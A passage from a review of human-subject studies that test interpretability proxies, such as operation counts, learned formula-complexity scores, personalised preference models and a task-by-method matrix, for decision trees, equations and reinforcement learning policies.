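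People were faster when the concepts had no names, even though this made the lines longer. So defining a variable such as z = 3θ + θ̇ in a policy may slow the reader, even though it lowers the feature count. But participants saw a different alien in every question, so they couldn't learn a concept once and reuse it, as an engineer who reads one policy for an afternoon could with z.

None of the changes to the rules significantly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues believe this is because they told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, so harder rules led to slower answers instead of wrong ones. Removing everyone who failed the practice questions must also have removed many people who would have made mistakes. An effect may still exist, since the fitted coefficients imply that going from two output terms to five reduced the odds of a correct answer by about 30%, although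 this was not significant after correction. Lage and colleagues also cite a house-price prediction experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people simulated longer explanations less accurately.

Participants answered counterfactual questions less accurately than simulation questions. In the experiments on size, counterfactual questions also took them 14 to 21 seconds longer, which is more time than eight extra lines added. A proxy that predicts how long people need to find an action may therefore greatly underestimate how long they need to work out the effect of a change.

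### Operation counts across model classes

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, tested a proxy on several model classes. They counted the operations a model performs to compute one output, which is close to what Kohler and colleagues later measured as running time. They predicted in advance that people would take longer and be less accurate when a model performed more operations.

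Slack and colleagues trained a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network with three hidden neurons on each of four artificial datasets. Logistic regression computes a weighted sum of the inputs, turns it into a number between 0 and 1, and answers "yes" if that number is at least 0.5. The datasets were simple enough for every model to reach 100% accuracy, which held performance fixed, as a validation should.

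Each of 1,000 participants worked through one model of each class in random order. They first calculated the output for a given input, filling in blanks for the arithmetic. Then one input value changed, and they gave the new answer without new blanks to fill in. Random guessing would be right half the time on either question. The analysis covers the 930 people who passed a simple addition test and said they had tried their best.

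| Model | Correct for the first input | Correct after the change | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

The differences between trees and logistic regressions were highly significant on every measure. A logistic regression uses a weighted sum, as does the rule "if 3θ + θ̇ > 0, push right", so these results are some of the best available evidence that lay readers follow a tree's comparisons more accurately than a weighted sum.

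The layout probably exaggerated the gap. After adding up the terms, participants had to calculate 1 / (1 + 2.7^(−total)) and check whether the result exceeded 0.5. They could have skipped this step, because the result exceeds 0.5 exactly when the total is positive. The printed example also includes a variable multiplied by zero. A one-line equation without these extras would have been a fairer comparison with the tree.

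The evidence for the operation count is weaker than the evidence on classes. People took longer as the number of operations rose, and some spent more than 30 minutes on a network, but accuracy fell clearly only for trees. A logistic regression performs the same number of operations for every input, so the four datasets give at most four different counts, too few to establish a trend. The paper's abstract nevertheless reports falling accuracy without limiting the claim to trees. All 15 published significance tests compare the classes with each other or with guessing, so none tests the operation count.

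The operation counts for logistic regressions and networks also didn't overlap. If people did worse with networks, we can't tell whether the cause was the number of operations or the type of model. In the hypothetical study, trees and equations have matching counts to avoid this problem.

The way operations are counted makes it even harder to compare trees with other policies. A tree that reaches its answer after 5 comparisons scores 17 operations, and one that needs 10 scores 32. Each comparison counts as three operations because the program also has to fetch a value and check whether it has reached a leaf. People looking at a diagram can see where the leaves are. This doesn't matter when comparing one tree with another, since the count rises steadily with the length of the path, but it makes trees look harder relative to equations than they are.

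Slack and colleagues' results therefore give some support to running time as a proxy for comparing trees with each other. They don't show that a tree and an equation with the same running time are equally hard to read. If the running time includes leaf checks that a reader ignores, it probably won't match how hard the tree is for that reader.

### A complexity formula learned from readers

A researcher can fit a proxy to human results instead of choosing one and then testing it. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020) did this for mathematical formulas in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*. They generated 1,000 random formulas from variables, constants, the four arithmetic operations, powers, square roots, sines and cosines. In an online survey, 334 people each answered eight multiple-choice questions. Four asked for a formula's output or its graph,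 and four asked about a formula's behavior as one variable changes, such as whether it is always defined. Participants also rated their confidence in each answer.

The researchers grouped formulas that had the same values on four features and kept the 73 groups with at least 10 answers. For each group they multiplied the share of correct answers by the average confidence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A group with 80% correct answers and an average confidence of two thirds would score 53%. They then fitted a linear model to these scores:

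score = 79.1 − 0.2ℓ − 0.5n₁ − 3.4n₂ − 4.5n₃

Here ℓ is the formula's size (its variables, constants and operations), n₁ is the number of operations, n₂ is the number of operations that aren't arithmetic, and n₃ is the number of times one such operation directly follows another, as in sin(cos x). On held-out groups, the model explained about 55% of the variation in the scores, and its mean absolute error was 26%. Predictions for a single reader would be worse, because averaging over at least 10 answers hides many of the differences between people.

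The table compares this model with the hand-set weights that Hein and colleagues used. An operation that isn't arithmetic counts towards three of the four features, so it lowers the score by 0.2 + 0.5 + 3.4 = 4.1 points. We did the calculations ourselves. The survey didn't include the hyperbolic tangent, so we treated it like the sines and cosines that the survey did include.

| Change to a formula | Hand-set cost | Learned cost |
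|---|---|---|
| Add a variable, as in "+ ρ" | 2 | 0.9 |
| Add a variable with a coefficient, as in "+ 3.9ρ̇" | 4 | 1.8 |
| Replace a multiplication with a division | 1 | 0 |
| Apply a hyperbolic tangent | 4 | 4.1 |
| Apply it directly to the result of another such function | 4 | 8.6 |

The hand-set weights penalize a hyperbolic tangent as much as two extra variables, while the learned weights penalize it as much as four or five, and a nested one as much as nine or ten. If the survey answers also apply to control policies, a search that uses the hand-set weights will accept nested functions too readily.

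The learned model does no better on the cart-pole formulas, though. It gives 73.5 to both the linear formula for the simulated cart-pole and the formula with a fraction for the physical one, and 72.6 to the textbook controller. It doesn't capture the difficulty of the fraction because it treats division like any other arithmetic operation. Like the hand-set weights, it also doesn't account for the age of the sensor readings. If the 26% error refers to points on the same scale, a one-point difference is meaningless anyway.

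Virgolin and colleagues then ran genetic programming with the model's score and prediction error as the two objectives. For comparison, they ran the same search with formula size in place of the learned score, repeating both searches 50 times on each of 13 datasets. Among the more accurate formulas on each Pareto front, those found with the learned score had significantly lower test error on 9 datasets. Formulas found with the learned score were often slightly longer but had fewer sines, exponentials and other non-arithmetic operations.

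Virgolin and colleagues judge these formulas "arguably more interpretable" from looking at them, but they didn't test the formulas on a second group of readers. That test matters because a search favors formulas with good scores, including ones that score well for the wrong reasons. A model fitted to random formulas may be much less reliable on formulas selected for their scores.

### Estimating each reader's own preferences

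A follow-up, *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation (ML-PIE)* (Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues, 2021), did show the results of the search to people. While genetic programming was running, the user repeatedly saw two formulas and clicked on the one they found more interpretable. A neural network was trained on these choices to estimate how interpretable that user would find a formula, and the search used its estimates. To save effort, the program showed the user the formulas with the most uncertain estimates. Sixty-one engineering students completed 94 runs of about 10 minutes each on data about house prices and credit.

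The researchers had each student's network rank about 9,000 formulas and compared the rankings with a measure that is 0 for identical rankings, about 1 for unrelated ones and 1.5 for reversed ones. The average difference was 0.13 between two students' rankings, about 0.2 between a student's ranking and the 2020 model's, and about 0.25 between a student's ranking and one based on formula size alone. On average, students agreed with each other more than with either general-purpose proxy, though some pairs of students differed by much more than 0.13.

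Some of that agreement comes from the method. Every network was first trained on the 2020 model's scores for 100 random formulas, and all used the same six features, so two users who clicked only a few times would have similar networks even if their opinions differed. The screen also showed each formula's size, which may have encouraged users to choose the smaller one.

At the end, users compared formulas from their own run with equally accurate ones from searches that used the 2020 model or formula size. They showed no clear preference among fairly simple formulas. For more complex ones, they preferred their own over those from the 2020 model by almost 15% on house prices and 10% on credit. They also preferred their own over those from the size-based search by 20% on house prices, but preferred the size-based ones by about 7% on credit, where even the accurate formulas were mostly plain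 sums.

This suggests that size is an adequate proxy for short formulas made of similar parts and a poorer one when the parts vary. But the study measured which formulas the students preferred. They didn't calculate anything with the formulas or know what the variables stood for. In the highway experiment by Tambwekar and Gombolay, people rated one form as more useful but made better predictions with another, so a proxy fitted to preferences could lead a search to formulas that people like but misread.

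Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to reinforcement learning in *Aligning Agent Policies with Preferences*. Their method collects user feedback during training, whereas existing methods collect it only afterwards. It alternates between evolving new policies and asking the user to choose between some of them, and uses the answers to guide the next round of evolution.

Milani and colleagues describe each policy by a short list of meaningful attributes, because a program can't learn a separate preference for every possible policy. For a decision tree, these might be the number of leaves, the number of variables and how easily a person could intervene. The program learns how much each attribute matters to the user, and can then estimate the user's opinion of a policy they have never seen. It also filters out policies that are worse than another on every attribute. Nearly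 everyone would choose a tree that has fewer leaves, uses fewer variables and is easier to override, so the program couldn't learn from that choice which attribute matters more.

In experiments on two environments, the method needed fewer questions and found policies that better matched the preferences, but these preferences were synthetic, generated without human users. The experiments show that the algorithm can recover a preference that exists, but not whether real users have preferences of this form. People may answer inconsistently, change their minds as they learn the task, or care about something that isn't on the list. The experiments also don't test whether people can predict the actions of the policies they would prefer. An experiment with people could test this with forward simulation at the end.

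### Recent work

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have correlated a proxy with human results across a set of reinforcement learning policies. The closest human studies each used only one policy. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning to work out the actions of a decision tree for Ms. Pac-Man. Qian and colleagues used the same design with 50 people. Neither study can show how the number of leaves affects readers, because the number is fixed in a single tree. They could have contrasted states that need few comparisons with states that need many, but four questions per person would be too few to establish much.

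Researchers outside reinforcement learning have compared proxies with human results, and their findings are mixed. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) examined counterfactual explanations, which state what would have to change for a model to give a different output. It compared seven automated metrics with people's ratings on several datasets. The size and even the direction of the correlations varied between datasets, and no metric or combination of metrics predicted the ratings reliably. A researcher who tested only one dataset could easily have concluded that one of the metrics was valid.

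*Clarity* (2026) reports a much stronger relation for models that first recognise named concepts in an input and then base their prediction on them. A score combining sparsity, precision and accuracy correlated at 0.97 with people's trust in the models, compared with 0.63 for sparsity alone. These correlations apparently rest on only eight data points, the number implied by the p-value of 0.093 reported for the 0.63 correlation. The study also measured trust, and people can trust a model they don't understand. Still, the result is a reason not to use sparsity as the only proxy.

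Billa et al. (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, say that they cannot directly compare interpretability across model classes, so they compare models only within each family, counting non-zero coefficients for linear models and nodes for trees. This restriction is sensible, but it doesn't validate the counts. They describe the counts as bounds on the cognitive effort of understanding a model, but they did not test readers. Even within trees, the best proxy may depend on the data. Slack and colleagues mention an experiment that used human feedback to help choose trees, where the favoured measure was sometimes the number of nodes and sometimes the average path length.

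### A matrix of tasks and methods

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed a way to discover which properties of a model matter to people without choosing a proxy in advance. Researchers would build a large matrix with a row for each real task and a column for each method. Each cell would record how well people did the task with that method, for example how well a decision tree of depth less than 4 helped doctors identify pneumonia patients under 30.

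An algorithm would then look for a few hidden factors that explain the whole matrix. It gives task i a set of numbers uᵢₖ and method j a set of numbers vⱼₖ, one for each factor k, so that

result of method j on task i ≈ Σ uᵢₖvⱼₖ

Online shops use similar calculations to predict which products a customer will like. Researchers could use this one to predict how well an untested method would suit a task. They would also try to work out what each factor stands for, such as time pressure or the number of cognitive chunks. They could then check whether a proxy such as the node count rises and falls with one of these factors.

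A matrix for policies might have rows for predicting the next push, finding a dangerous state and deciding whether an update is an improvement, and columns for trees with 16 leaves, pairs of fuzzy rules and linear equations with four variables. Existing studies would fill only a few cells, and because they measured different outcomes, their results couldn't be combined in one matrix without new experiments.

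Doshi-Velez and Kim admit that the matrix would be expensive, because every cell needs an experiment in a real application. They suggest shared collections of problems with access to experts, like the dataset collections that machine learning researchers already use. Cheaper experiments with simplified tasks could test single factors first, as Lage and colleagues did with new concepts.

Even a small matrix could test whether rules and equations belong on one scale. If a single factor explained the results and every task had a positive weight on it, the methods would rank in the same order on every task, and one interpretability score would be enough. If people predicted actions better with a tree but judged the effect of a larger angle better with an equation, the matrix would need at least two factors, and no single proxy could rank the two forms correctly for both tasks.
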